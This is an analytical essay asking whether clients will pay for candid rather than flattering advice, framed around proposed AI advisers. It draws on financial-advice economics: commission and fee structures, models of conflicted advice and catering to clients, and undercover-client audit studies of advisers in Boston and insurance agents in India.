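# Whether clients pay for candid advice: evidence from financial advisory markets

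## How financial advisers are paid, and what demand for candour would look like

It is an open question whether anyone would pay for an AI adviser whose job was to contradict its customer, but the market for financial advice offers a good deal of relevant evidence. An AI that perfectly obeyed its principal (the person or body it takes instructions from) would also carry out the principal's mistakes. Windows on Theory's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) lists "overly obedient AI" among the scenarios that would make the technology riskier even if engineers learned to build systems that follow instructions and report honestly. One proposed remedy is an adviser that improves the principal's judgment. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue in *The importance of AI character* that the quality of political and corporate decisions will depend partly on whether AI systems push back against reckless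 ideas, and *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a Socratic questioner that would prod its user to think harder. Such advisers would need customers, and Goldhaber, who favours building them, grants in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* that the average user might still prefer flattery.

Human financial advisers have faced this problem for much longer. They help people save, invest and draw an income in retirement, and their most useful advice is often unwelcome, such as that a favourite share takes up too much of the portfolio or that the money would do more good paying off a mortgage. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, surveyed advice firms in 2025 and put the British market at about 31,000 advisers, 4.1 million clients and £1 trillion of assets. A typical client has £250,000 and brings in £2,000 of revenue a year. So people do pay for advice,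 but it is harder to say what they think they are buying, partly because of how advisers are paid.

### Commission and fees

A commission is a payment to the adviser from the maker of the product the client buys. The maker recovers the money through the product's charges, so the client bears the cost without paying the adviser directly. Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, distinguishes initial commission, a percentage of the purchase that the adviser receives straight away, from trail commission, an annual percentage of the investment's value. Trail commission is typically 0.5% a year over the lifetime of the product, according to the FCA's *Trail commission* (2016).

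British advisers' standard terms used to be 3% at the start and 0.5% a year, according to Brittain's *Adviser charging*. Candid Money (2011), a personal finance blog, reported that a typical fund took 1.5% a year, of which 0.5% went to the adviser, about 0.25% to the platform (the online service through which the client held the fund) and the remaining 0.75% to the fund company. Many advisers sent no bill of their own, which made the advice seem free, as Morningstar explained. Since the end of 2012, British rules have barred product makers from offering advisers commission on new retail investment advice, though some trail commission on older sales continues, according to the FCA's *Adviser charging*.

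Commission is still the most common arrangement in the European Economic Area as a whole. The *Report on total costs of investing in UCITS and AIFs* (2025), from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, uses a simplified example of €10,000 invested in a fund for one year. The fund charges €148 in ongoing costs and passes €64 of that to the bank or adviser that distributes it. The investor bears the €64 but cannot clearly see how much of it pays for each part of the service.

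In fee-only advice, only the client pays the adviser, as a percentage of assets, a flat sum or an hourly rate. Thomas, in *How much financial advice costs*, a guide from the British consumer organisation Which?, cites FCA averages of 2.4% of the sum invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year for ongoing advice. The average hourly rate in 2026 was £205. Flat fees vary widely. Some investment platforms sell a single advice session for about £500 to £1,000, usually with an adviser who can recommend only the platform's own products.

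The table below applies each arrangement to £100,000. The rates are illustrative. The commissions are the old British norms, the percentages are the averages that Thomas cites, the flat fee is the top of the platforms' range, and the ten hours are an assumption. Every percentage applies to the full £100,000, with no growth. The last column shows the first-year income that the adviser would lose by recommending that the client spend £40,000 of the money on repaying a mortgage, supposing that this is the client's best option.

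| Way of paying | Illustrative rate | Adviser's income, first year | Each later year | First-year income lost by recommending the mortgage repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial commission | 3% once | £3,000 | nothing | £1,200 |
| Trail commission | 0.5% a year | £500 | £500 | £200 |
| Percentage of assets | 2.4% once, plus 0.8% a year | £3,200 | £800 | £1,280 |
| Flat fee | £1,000 once | £1,000 | nothing, unless the client returns | nothing |
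| Hourly fee | 10 hours at £205 | £2,050 | nothing, unless the client returns | nothing |

Advisers normally received both commissions, so an adviser on the old terms earned £3,500 in the first year out of £4,500 of product charges. Clients who pay a percentage fee pay it on top of the product charges. Thomas puts the combined charge for ongoing advice and products at 1.9% a year, or £1,900 on this pot. Actual advice prices are close to those in the illustration. For a £100,000 plan with five years of advice, Thomas reports an average of £2,326 upfront and £3,975 over the five years, or £795 a year.

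The mortgage column shows that fee-only advice can still involve a conflict of interest, where the adviser earns more from one recommendation than another, regardless of what suits the client. An adviser on a percentage fee loses £1,280 by recommending the repayment, almost as much as the £1,400 that an adviser on the two commissions loses. The percentage fee does remove the adviser's financial reason to prefer one fund over another, which is a real gain because fund costs vary widely. Hourly advisers have no financial stake in either choice, but they earn more from longer jobs.

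### Index funds and active funds

An index fund tracks a whole market and charges low fees. An active fund charges more because its manager selects investments to try to beat the market. Either can provide diversification, which means spreading money over many companies so that the failure of one does little damage. A client with a third of her savings in her employer's shares is poorly diversified. If the employer fails, she could lose both her job and that third of her savings.

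ESMA found that total costs for retail investors ranged from 0.5% a year for passive bond funds to 2% for active share funds, although some of that gap reflects the difference between bonds and shares. The textbook case for index funds rests mostly on the fact that investors in a market together earn the market's return before costs, so the average actively managed pound earns roughly that return minus a higher charge than an index fund's. Some active funds do better, but they are hard to pick beforehand. If £100,000 grows at 5% a year before charges, after twenty years it reaches about £241,000 with an annual charge of 0.5%, and about £199,000 with a charge of 1.5%.

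A fund with a low charge also has little money to pay advisers. A fund that charges 0.5% in total cannot pay 0.5% in trail commission and stay in business, so an adviser who relies on commission has a reason not to mention it. The client is unlikely to notice the difference between the two charges, because in the first year it is about £1,000 on £100,000, and the stock market can move the portfolio by that much in an ordinary week.

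### Why clients struggle to judge advice

Economists call advice of this kind a credence good, a term that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) trace to Michael Darby and Edi Karni in 1973. The seller of a credence good knows more than the buyer before the sale, and the buyer often cannot check the quality even after using it. In *The Economics of Advice*, Emons and Lenhard (2023) distinguish the advice from the product. When an investor chooses between a bond fund, a commodity fund and a share fund, the fund she buys is an experience good, because she learns over time how well it suits her. But the recommendation is a credence good, because she never learns whether one of the other two would have suited her better.

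That last claim is a little too strong for investments, since anyone can look up what the other funds returned. But returns mostly show how events turned out rather than how sound the advice was, and one client with one portfolio sees far too few outcomes to tell skill from luck.

She might instead judge the advice by its content. *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025) describes an experiment in which employees of firms around Boston were randomly assigned to watch a video of an adviser arguing for either active or passive investing. Participants who knew more about finance, and so tended to need advice less, were able to recognise good advice. They rated the passive advice higher and marked down advisers who tried to talk them out of passive investing. Those who knew less rated all the advice about the same, and either video could persuade them.

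Satisfaction surveys do not reliably show whether advice was candid. In the FCA's 2024 survey of consumers, 87% of those who had taken advice called it clear and understandable and 85% were confident in it, but clients whose advisers had skilfully flattered them would probably say the same. Price is also a poor guide to candour. Brown reports in *Attitudes to ongoing fees look set to remain despite FCA push* that the regulator found no noticeable difference in features between ongoing services costing 1% a year and others.

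### Candid advice and unconflicted advice

An adviser is candid when they tell the client what they have good reason to think is true and useful, even if it contradicts the client's view or reduces the adviser's income. Most regulation of advisers targets conflicts of interest rather than candour. Removing those conflicts should make advice more candid, but does not guarantee it.

Perhaps the simplest cure for conflicts of interest, which Emons and Lenhard mention, is to separate recommending from selling, as when a doctor prescribes a drug and a pharmacist sells it. The doctor then earns nothing from the drug, but can still prescribe what the patient asked for so that the patient comes back. Similarly, an adviser paid by the hour can still speak well of technology shares to a client who loves them. This is catering, which means shaping advice to fit what the client already believes in order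 to win or keep the client. Advisers who earn no commission can still have a reason to do it if the client is free to leave.

Advisers may also contradict clients to make a sale. According to Schoar, when undercover clients in Boston and New York presented portfolios of index funds, advisers pushed them towards active funds, and brokers pushed harder than advisers with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Someone who measured candour only by counting disagreements would wrongly rate these advisers as candid.

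Honest advice is sometimes also profitable for the adviser. An adviser on commission who tells a client to sell her employer's shares and buy a spread of funds is giving sound advice and earning from it. That adviser may well be candid, but the conversation is not evidence of it. Cases are informative when an adviser stands to lose something by telling the truth, whether income, as in the mortgage example, or the goodwill of a client who wanted to hear something else.

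### Three tests of demand

Three tests of demand for candour are whether clients accept candid advice when it is free, whether they pay for it when they can see the price, and whether they follow it. The tests are separate because clients can welcome candid advice without being willing to buy it, or buy it and then not act on it.

If investors turn down good advice that is free, price cannot be the reason, though distrust or lack of time still could be. Accepting a free offer is weaker evidence than refusing one, because investors who take a free meeting need not listen to the advice.

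The payment test needs a price that clients can see, because paying a hidden one doesn't show that they value the advice. The client who paid £3,500 through product charges may have believed that she was paying nothing. Percentage fees are only partly visible. Thomas notes that advisers generally collect them by selling some of the client's investments, so no bill arrives, and Moneysmart, the Australian government's guidance service, suggests asking for the fee in dollars because the percentage can look much smaller. Clients may also keep paying out of inertia. Some 88% of British advised clients receive ongoing advice, and Brown describes the regulator's suspicion that ongoing fees have become the default. If so, many clients who keep paying have not made a fresh decision to buy.

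Asking people what they would pay avoids these problems but introduces another, because respondents don't have to pay the amount they name. According to King's *FAMR and RDR review*, participants in a 2020 FCA study said they would pay about £250 for advice if they had £10,000, £25,000 or £50,000 to invest. At a rate of 2.4%, initial advice on £50,000 would cost £1,200.

Even when clients can see exactly what they pay, the fee buys several things at once. Portfolio Adviser's *Advisers’ ongoing fees creeping up towards 1%* describes research finding that clients mostly value trust in the adviser, the quality of the planning and investment performance. A fee of £2,000 a year may also cover tax work, paperwork and somebody to ring when markets fall. To show that clients pay for candour, researchers would have to compare services that differ mainly in candour, or track what happens to an adviser's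 business after the adviser gives unwelcome advice.

The third test is whether the client acted on the advice, for example by selling the shares, moving to the cheaper fund or repaying the mortgage. Advice that nobody follows may still have been worth hearing, but it cannot have improved the portfolio. Whether advice is followed depends partly on who has to act. A client who gets a written plan must carry it out herself, perhaps months later and against her own inclinations, whereas one who has handed over management of the portfolio only has to leave the adviser alone. High compliance in the second arrangement may therefore be due more to delegation than to persuasion.

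## Economic models of why advice is bent

The two main economic explanations for advice that is not candid are commissions and advisers' catering to clients who would otherwise leave. If commissions are the only cause, clients who understand them should be willing to pay for better advice. If clients reward agreement, changing who pays the adviser will not help much.

### How a commission changes a recommendation

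Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani built several models of the payment explanation, the simplest of which is in *How (not) to pay for advice* (2011). A client chooses between a basic option, such as Treasury bills, and a premium product, such as a managed fund. The basic option suits most clients, but the fund suits some. The adviser looks into the client's circumstances and estimates the probability, q, that the fund is right for her. If she buys it, the adviser earns a commission, t. If she ends up with the wrong option, the adviser loses an amount, L, which covers fines, lost business and any discomfort at having harmed her.

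Recommending the fund is therefore worth t − (1 − q)L to the adviser on average, and recommending the basic option is worth −qL. The adviser recommends the fund whenever q is above this cutoff:

q* = 1/2 − t/(2L)

With no commission the cutoff is 1/2, so the adviser recommends whichever option is more likely to suit the client. A higher commission lowers the cutoff. Once the commission t reaches L, the cutoff is zero and the adviser recommends the fund to every client.

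Suppose that an unsuitable fund pays the adviser £700 more than the suitable alternative. The expected penalty for selling it is £200, for example a 5% chance of losing £4,000. The adviser also cares about the client, and would give up £300 to avoid putting her in the wrong fund. L, the adviser's total expected loss from misselling, is then £500, so misselling leaves the adviser £200 better off even when the fund is certainly wrong for her. A regulator would have to double the expected penalty to £400 to make the adviser indifferent.

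A smaller commission still bends advice in doubtful cases. With a £300 commission, the adviser would not sell a fund that was certainly wrong for the client, but would recommend it if the chance that it suited her were above 0.2. The adviser would therefore tell a client with a one-in-four chance to buy it.

Firms let their own staff missell even though it can cost them a great deal. British financial institutions reportedly paid £12 billion in compensation after a 1994 review of private pension sales, a case mentioned in *Misselling through Agents* (2009). In that paper, Inderst and Ottaviani argue that misselling arises because firms give salespeople two conflicting jobs, finding customers and advising them. The firm sees whether a sale took place and sometimes learns of a complaint. When there is no sale, it cannot tell whether the salesperson did nothing or found a customer and honestly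 advised her not to buy.

The paper's appendix has a simpler version of the model, which can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the effort of looking for a customer is worth £50 to the salesperson, the search succeeds half the time, and the product suits half of the customers found. Only one search in four ends in an honest sale, so the bonus for a sale must be at least £200 to make searching worthwhile. But that bonus also gives the salesperson a reason to sell to unsuitable customers. If the firm catches one bad sale in five, and pays the salesperson nothing when it does, it must offer a salary of £800 even when there is no sale. Otherwise the salesperson would earn less by turning an unsuitable customer away than by risking the bad sale. If the effort of searching doubles, the bonus rises to £400 and the salary to £1,600.

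Honest advice is expensive for the firm, so it settles for a lower standard than a regulator would choose. Competition can make this worse, because new rivals make customers harder to find and so push up the sales bonus. It can also help by lowering prices, which makes each sale less tempting. Having one person find customers and another advise them raises the standard.

Customers in this model expect some misselling and will pay less for the product because of it. The firm would earn more if it could prove to them how it pays its staff, since they would then trust the advice more and accept a higher price. Candour therefore has commercial value only if customers can verify the pay scheme, and Inderst and Ottaviani doubt that a firm's own disclosure would be credible.

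### Wary and naive clients

*How (not) to pay for advice* distinguishes two kinds of client. A wary client cannot see the commission, but she infers from the fund's high price that its maker has a reason to pay the adviser to sell it, so she discounts the recommendation. A naive client also knows the price, and is mistaken only in believing that the adviser is unbiased whatever the fund costs.

If all clients are wary, the market can solve the problem by itself. The fund's maker sets a price that just covers its costs, which leaves no margin for commission, and clients pay the adviser a fee up front. If all clients are naive, they pay no up-front fee. The fund is expensive and its maker pays the adviser a high commission, because clients underestimate how often they will end up buying it.

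Extending the earlier example shows why a naive client turns down a cheaper deal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the fund suits her, the right choice is worth £2,000 more to her than the wrong one, and an adviser can tell which choice is right. One adviser charges nothing but receives £700 of the fund's £1,000 in charges. Another charges £400 and can get her the same fund without those charges. The table gives averages relative to taking the basic option without advice.

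| | "Free" advice, as the naive client imagines it | "Free" advice in reality | Advice for a £400 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser recommends the fund | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Gain or loss from how well the choice suits her | +£600 | −£800 | +£600 |
| Charges or fee | £300 | £1,000 | £400 |
| Overall | +£300 | −£1,800 | +£200 |

The adviser with the £700 commission recommends the fund to everyone. The naive client thinks that she will buy it only if it suits her, so she puts the expected charge at 30% of £1,000, or £300, and refuses to pay a £400 fee for advice. She then pays the full £1,000 charge, and seven times in ten she also gets the wrong investment. A wary client realises that the "free" recommendation would be the same whatever her circumstances, so she pays £400 for advice that is worth £600 to her.

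Real clients may be further off than this, because many don't notice the product's charges at all and compare £400 with nothing. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey by Chater, Inderst and Huck of about six thousand Europeans who had recently bought financial products. More than half thought that advisers, or the staff of a firm selling its own products, gave completely independent advice. Only around 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker reported paying a direct fee.

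When both kinds of client are in the market, the outcome depends on whether firms can make more than one offer. If they can make only one and enough clients are wary, the honest offer prevails and naive clients benefit too. If firms can make two, wary clients pay the fee and naive clients take the "free" advice. A small fee-only sector alongside a large commission-based one fits the second case. The size of the fee-only sector would then indicate how many clients understand the conflict of interest, but would be weak evidence of how many would value candour if they did. Firms have little reason to explain the conflict, because naive clients remain more profitable even under competition.

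Clients who pay no fee may still be wary. For wary clients to get honest advice, the adviser must collect the fee and hand much of it to the fund's maker as a lump sum, which is hard to imagine between an independent adviser and a large fund company. Inderst and Ottaviani find that without such transfers, even wary clients pay no fee and receive biased advice, though it is less biased than the advice naive clients get. They also mention that clients may dislike an up-front fee because it is a certain loss, whereas a product's charges apply only if the client buys it.

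In the basic model, a ban on commissions protects naive clients, and so does disclosure if it makes them wary. *The Market for Conflicted Advice* (Chang and Szydlowski, 2020) models a market in which advisers compete for clients through the information they provide, and some clients are better informed than others. In this model, a ban improves the information but does not leave clients better off, so more accurate advice after a ban would not by itself show that clients had gained. Educating the least informed clients benefits them and everyone else.

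### When commissions improve advice

Commissions can also improve advice, because finding out whether a specialised product suits a client takes work. An adviser who earns the same either way, and who knows that the specialised product suits only 30% of clients, can fairly safely recommend the basic product to everyone. Bar-Isaac (2009), in a discussion of *How (not) to pay for advice*, points out that an up-front fee does not help with this. Once paid, it gives the client no influence over how hard the adviser works.

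A moderate commission makes the adviser less sure what to recommend before investigating, and so gives them more reason to investigate. In the running example, where L is £500, this effect is strongest at a commission of £200. The cutoff is then 0.3, the same as the adviser's starting estimate, so almost anything the adviser learns will determine the recommendation. Above £200 the incentive to investigate weakens, and from £500 upwards it disappears because the adviser recommends the fund regardless. Inderst and Ottaviani show that the client is most likely to get the right product when the commission is above zero, but in this example that means between £0 and £200, so their result does not justify a commission of £700.

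Inderst (2010), in *Misselling (financial) products*, models an adviser whom a firm motivates with commissions and the threat of dismissal. In the model, the standard of advice rises with commissions up to a limit, presumably because a well-paid adviser has more to lose if caught giving bad advice.

The third argument, from Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011), concerns two rival firms that pay the same adviser. The adviser's cutoff depends only on the difference between their commissions, so if both firms pay £700, the advice is as balanced as if neither paid anything. A firm with lower costs can afford a higher commission and wins more recommendations. This is efficient up to a point, because more people should get the product that costs less to make.

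Disclosure reduces both firms' commissions in this model, but it reduces the low-cost firm's by more. This is harmful when advisers care a lot about suitability, because the low-cost firm already sells too little, and helpful when they care little, because it sells too much. According to Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, most brokers do care, since they depend on repeat business and word of mouth.

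This last argument probably does not apply to index funds, which are the most important case for ordinary investors. Both firms in the model charge as much as the client will pay, so lower costs leave a bigger margin and more money for commission. An index fund instead passes its low costs on to the investor. Efficiency in the model also includes the firms' profits, so an outcome can be efficient even if the client does not do well.

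### Clients who pay for reassurance

The models so far assume that clients want the right product and would pay for help finding it. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015), in *Money Doctors*, doubt that most clients are paying for this help. They cite an estimate that American mutual funds trail passive strategies by 0.67% a year after fees. Some studies put the shortfall at 2% when the cost of brokers and advisers is included. It is hard to see why clients would accept this shortfall if they were comfortable buying an index fund on their own and hired managers only to do better.

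"Money Doctors" (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) argues that many people are too anxious to take investment risks alone, so they hire someone they trust, much as a patient goes to a familiar doctor even for routine advice that any doctor would give. In the paper's model, this trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising, not past returns.

In the model, an investor puts a share x of her wealth into a risky asset. She values the result at its expected return minus a/2 times its variance, where a measures her anxiety. On her own her anxiety is infinite and she leaves everything in the bank. With the manager she trusts most it is a, and with a rival manager it is a/τ, where τ is between 0 and 1. If the asset should return R more than cash, with variance σ, and her trusted manager charges f, her best choice is:

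x = (R − f)/(aσ)

An offer from the manager a client trusts is worth (R − f)²/(2aσ) to her, where f is the fee. A rival's offer at the same fee is worth only a fraction τ as much. If R is 5%, the rival charges 0.5% and τ is 0.64, she will stay with the manager she trusts at any fee up to 1.4%, although both managers would buy the same assets. Fees therefore do not fall to cost even when managers compete.

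If her expectations are accurate, this arrangement is good for her. She earns less than the market but more than she would by keeping her money in the bank, and she worries less. Her reasons for paying may be unrelated to candour.

In the model, both the manager's fees and the amount that a client invests rise in proportion to the return she expects. If she believes that technology shares will return twice as much as they really will, and thinks them no riskier, the manager's fee income is four times what it would be if she knew the truth. The manager would lose three quarters of that income by correcting her. Gennaioli and colleagues conclude that managers have a strong incentive to cater to clients' beliefs. In their example, managers who specialised in cheap, unfashionable shares had good reason to move into technology shares during the internet bubble because their clients wanted them,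 even if the managers knew that the prices were too high.

A good record attracts new clients, which gives managers some reason not to bend their advice. But trust weakens that incentive, because trusting clients are slower to move to a manager with better results.

An adviser who loses clients by being candid may have to charge the rest much more. In a hypothetical example, two advisers each start with 100 clients and charge £1,000 a year. The agreeable one keeps 90 and earns £90,000 the next year. The candid one keeps 60 and must charge each £1,500 to earn as much, assuming the higher price drives nobody else away. If the same proportions leave every year, clients pay the agreeable adviser ten annual fees on average and the candid one two and a half, so the candid adviser must charge £4,000 a year to earn the same total from each client. Serving fewer clients also costs less, which lowers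 the price the candid adviser needs. If each client costs £600 a year to serve, the candid adviser can match the other's profit in the second year by charging £1,200.

These retention rates are invented, and *Money Doctors* does not provide real ones. It treats trust as permanent, so an honest warning neither damages nor strengthens it. But clients may accept bad news more readily from someone they trust, or may stay loyal for years to an adviser whose warning turns out to be right. Either effect would narrow the gap between 60% and 90%.

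### Telling the two explanations apart

Much of the evidence on poor advice fits both explanations. If a client loves an expensive technology fund and her adviser praises it, the adviser may want the commission or want to keep her happy. The table lists observations for which the two explanations make different predictions.

| Observation | Prediction if payment is the cause | Prediction if catering is the cause |
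|---|---|---|
| An adviser stops receiving commission | The advice improves | The advice stays much the same |
| Two clients with similar finances and opposite beliefs see the same adviser | Both hear the same recommendation | Each hears support for her own view |
| A client already holds cheap index funds and likes them | The adviser argues for dearer funds | The adviser praises the index funds |
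| Clients learn how the adviser earns money | They discount the advice or switch to paying a fee | Most carry on as before |
| An adviser gives unwelcome but sound advice at an unchanged fee | Most clients stay | Many clients leave |

The case of the client with index funds is especially informative, because the adviser cannot both please her and earn the commission. The last observation bears most directly on whether candour can pay for itself, but making it requires records of which clients left and what their advisers had told them.

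The two causes can also work together. An adviser might agree with a client's opinions to win her trust, then use that trust to sell her a fund with a high commission. A ban on commissions would then also reduce some of the catering, because advisers would gain less from it. So an improvement in advice after a ban would not prove that clients had been willing to hear the truth all along.

Both sets of models generally assume that the adviser knows better than the client. But some advisers may sincerely believe that expensive active funds are worth the money. They would recommend these funds even without a commission, and even to clients who would be happy to hear otherwise.

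## Undercover clients test what advisers say

In 2008, researchers sent people posing as four kinds of client, including one who already held cheap index funds, to see advisers around Boston. This was an audit study, an experiment in which trained people pose as clients with assigned stories and record how sellers respond. Because the researchers had invented each client's circumstances, they could judge whether a recommendation suited the client, which a real client usually can't.

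### Four portfolios in Boston

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, analysed 284 visits between April and August 2008. Each auditor brought one of four portfolios:

- **Return-chasing.** About 30% of the money was in sectors that had recently done well, and the auditor asked about putting a large share into them.
- **Employer's shares.** About 30% was in the shares of the company where the auditor claimed to work, and the auditor asked about investing heavily in them.
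- **Index funds.** The portfolio was cheap and well diversified, and the auditor asked about investing in index funds.
- **Cash.** The auditor held cash and bank deposits and asked for general advice. This was the control group.

Auditors had 24 hours after each appointment to fill in an online survey, according to *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief from the behavioural research organisation ideas42. The visits ended early, as the financial crisis deepened. Lehman Brothers failed the following month, and advice from that autumn would have been hard to compare with advice from the spring.

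The researchers chose the portfolios to separate the client's interest from the adviser's. Chasing past returns is usually a mistake, but it generates trades that earn the adviser commissions. Holding a large stake in one's employer is also a mistake, and the adviser earns nothing while the client keeps the shares. Index funds are a sound choice but earn the adviser little or nothing.

| Client's portfolio | Sound response | Response that pays the adviser | Visits in which the adviser supported the existing strategy |
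|---|---|---|---|
| Return-chasing | Disagree | Agree | 19.4% |
| Employer's shares | Disagree | Disagree | 9.7% |
| Index funds | Agree | Disagree | 2.4% |

Advisers gave the least support to the clients who had invested most sensibly, urging a change of strategy in 85.4% of the visits in which the client held index funds. This is what one would expect if commissions, rather than a wish to please clients, distort the advice.

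Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If the 284 visits were split evenly, each portfolio had 71, and the gap between 9.7% and 2.4% is about five visits. Advisers' hostility to index funds is much harder to attribute to chance. In a regression on 204 visits that adjusts for the auditor's age, income and sum to invest, Schoar estimates that advisers were 40 percentage points more likely to discourage the index-fund strategy than the return-chasing one, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The estimated difference between the employer's shares and return-chasing was 11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

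Advisers recommended active funds in about half of all visits and index funds in 7.5%. About 30% gave no specific advice until the client had transferred the money, so clients could not judge beforehand whether these advisers would be candid.

### Advisers who contradicted their clients

Summaries of the Boston audit tend to make the advisers sound more agreeable than they were. ideas42 lists the 7.5% figure among its highlights. The figure is accurate, but it doesn't measure how advisers treated clients' opinions. Leaving out the advisers who gave no specific advice would raise it to about 11%. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), who ran similar audits in India, describe the Boston advisers as "catering to client preferences". But Mullainathan and colleagues themselves wrote that advisers often reinforce biases that are in the advisers'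 interests.

Advisers supported return-chasing, the client mistake that paid them best, in fewer than one visit in five. They encouraged return-chasers more than other clients, and in that relative sense they reinforced a profitable bias, but this doesn't show that they told most clients what they wanted to hear. They often contradicted clients, most often when doing so earned fees. When they did cater to clients, it was mainly in their first reactions to a portfolio, before they discussed what the client should do.

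The advisers were trying to win a stranger's business, and most of them apparently did not expect disagreement to lose it. But disagreeing rarely meant giving up income. An adviser who warned a return-chaser off last year's best sector could still recommend another kind of active fund. None of the auditors presented a case like the mortgage repayment, where the honest answer costs the adviser income. The study therefore shows that advisers will contradict clients when they can profit from it, but gives little evidence on whether they will do so at their own expense.

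Schoar has since reported much the same pattern in a larger sample of 456 visits in the Boston and New York areas. Advisers encouraged more of the current strategy in 13% of visits and suggested a change in 67%. They recommended active funds in 50% and index funds in 10%. They were reasonably thorough in other ways. 85% asked the client's age, 79% asked about income and 60% brought up fees without prompting.

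After 70% of these visits, auditors said they would go back to the adviser with their own money. Advisers suggested a change in 67% of visits, so in at least 37% the adviser suggested a change and the auditor was still willing to return. However, some of those visits involved the cash portfolio, whose owner had come looking for a change. The auditors were also hearing criticism of an invented portfolio, which is easier to accept than criticism of one's own, and they did not actually have to go back.

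The 70% figure is less encouraging about whether clients can recognise good advice. The auditors had been trained, yet most were willing to return to advisers who, as a group, recommended index funds one time in ten. They may have liked the adviser's manner or thoroughness, and the survey answer does not separate these from the quality of the recommendation.

### Mistaken beliefs and Indian life insurance

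In the Boston study, each auditor's portfolio reflected both a financial position and an opinion, so it is hard to tell which one advisers were responding to. Anagol and colleagues separated the two by sending auditors to life insurance agents in two Indian cities and randomly varying both what the client needed and what he said he believed.

The choice was between term and whole life insurance. Term insurance pays out only if the policyholder dies within a set period. Whole life insurance, like endowment insurance, combines cover with a savings plan and costs several times as much. The savings part is usually a poor deal, partly because the yearly bonuses are a percentage of the original cover and do not compound.

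In one of the paper's examples, a 35-year-old man has 15,140 rupees a year to spend for ten years. An endowment policy from the insurer ICICI Prudential would pay him about 138,000 rupees if he survived the ten years, or pay his family a little over 200,000 if he died. He could instead buy term insurance for 3,409 rupees a year and put the remaining 11,731 into government savings certificates that earn 8%. He would have about 170,000 rupees after ten years, 23% more than from the endowment policy, and his family would have roughly ten times as much cover during that time.

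The agent, however, would earn more by selling the endowment policy. In one bank's arrangement with MetLife, first-year commission could reach 35% of the premium on whole life policies and 25% on term policies. At those rates, the agent in the example would earn about 5,300 rupees in the first year from the endowment policy and about 850 from the term policy.

During the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent proposed a whole life or endowment policy. The researchers then had the auditors say explicitly that they wanted cover against risk and add, "If I need to save, I prefer to save in a bank." With that script, 9% of agents recommended term insurance. The full study included 229 audits in Ahmedabad and 594 in Chennai, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation. Only five auditors did the visits in Ahmedabad and four in Chennai, so the results depended a good deal on how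 a few people acted. To limit this, the researchers gave them scripts to memorise and did not tell them what the study was about.

In the experiment on beliefs, some auditors described a need for cheap cover, which suits term insurance. Others described a need that suits whole life insurance, such as trouble sticking to a savings plan. The researchers separately assigned each auditor an initial preference for one of the two policies, so some auditors preferred the policy that didn't suit their need. Agents responded to the stated preference about as much as to the need, whereas an agent who was only matching clients to products would have ignored the preference.

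Agents leaned towards what the client said he wanted even when he needed the whole life policy and mistakenly preferred term insurance, so that correcting him would have been both honest and lucrative. Anagol and colleagues infer that contradicting a client makes a sale less likely. Given the commissions in the example, a purely selfish agent would go along with such a client only if agreeing made a sale more than six times as likely. For instance, an agent who expected to close 60% of sales by agreeing would have to expect to close less than 10% by arguing.

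A more innocent explanation is that an agent may reasonably take a request for term insurance as a sign that the client knows something about his own affairs that he has not mentioned. The client may also seem better informed, and therefore harder to sell to. The auditors described their needs explicitly, which weakens this explanation without ruling it out.

Commissions still influenced advice even when agents catered to clients. Agents recommended expensive, unsuitable products in 60% to 90% of visits, depending on the version of the experiment. Clients' stated beliefs changed some recommendations, but most agents still tried to sell the more expensive policy. In the published version of the study, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) add that agents seemed to focus on maximising the premiums clients paid.

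Three further experiments in the 2013 version varied the conditions of the sale:

- **Competition.** Some auditors said they had learned about insurance from another agent from whom they might buy, and others said they had learned about it from a friend. Agents who thought they had a rival gave better advice.
- **Client knowledge.** Auditors who seemed to know less about insurance were more likely to get the wrong recommendation.
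- **Disclosure.** From July 2010, Indian agents had to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which combine insurance with an investment. Agents became much less likely to recommend these policies and turned to whole life policies, whose commissions were higher and still hidden.

Competition made agents more accurate, even though agents who agree with clients for fear of losing them should become more agreeable when they have a rival. Perhaps an agent who suspects that the client has already heard the truth has less to gain by hiding it. Agents also avoided the product whose commission clients could see, presumably because they expected clients to object to it. This result bears on whether clients will pay for advice when they can see its price.

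The Boston advisers were blunt and the Indian agents deferential, but both seem to have agreed with clients when agreeing could lead to a sale. Boston clients already had money invested, and an adviser who approved of a client's index funds had nothing to sell her. In India the clients came to buy insurance, so an agent who agreed with a client could sell him a policy on the spot, even if it was a less profitable one.

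Both studies recorded sellers' behaviour, which reflects their guesses about how clients will respond to contradiction. Neither measured how real clients respond, because no auditor bought anything. Experienced sellers probably guess fairly well, but an agent who never contradicts clients will not find out how many would have stayed if contradicted.

### Salespeople with the title of adviser

Some financial planners objected that the Boston auditors had visited salespeople and hardly any real advisers. Most of the people the auditors saw worked for banks and retail brokerages, and few seemed to have a planning qualification. American rules at the time required such staff to recommend suitable products, a weaker standard than registered investment advisers' fiduciary duty to act in the client's interest.

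Schoar's finding that brokers pushed active funds harder than fiduciary advisers did supports part of the objection, so the Boston figures are not a reliable estimate for the whole profession, and certainly not for planners who charge by the hour. They are a better guide to what a person of moderate means was likely to hear, because the auditors had roughly $50,000 or $100,000 to invest and the researchers left out most independent advisers as too expensive for people with less money. The objectors replied that some planners did serve middle-income clients. But a client who met a man at her bank with "financial adviser" on his business card had no easy way to tell which kind of adviser he was.

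The objection also limits what the audit can show about demand. If clients went to the bank even though candid planners were available nearby, they may have preferred the bank, been put off by the planners' fees, or not known about the planners. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers chose which advisers the auditors visited.

An adviser who wanted only to be paid could have charged a fee and left the client's index funds alone. This weakens a related objection, that moving her out of the funds may simply be a way of billing her for advice. Billing would be a less sinister motive, since a client who wants advice has to pay for it somehow.

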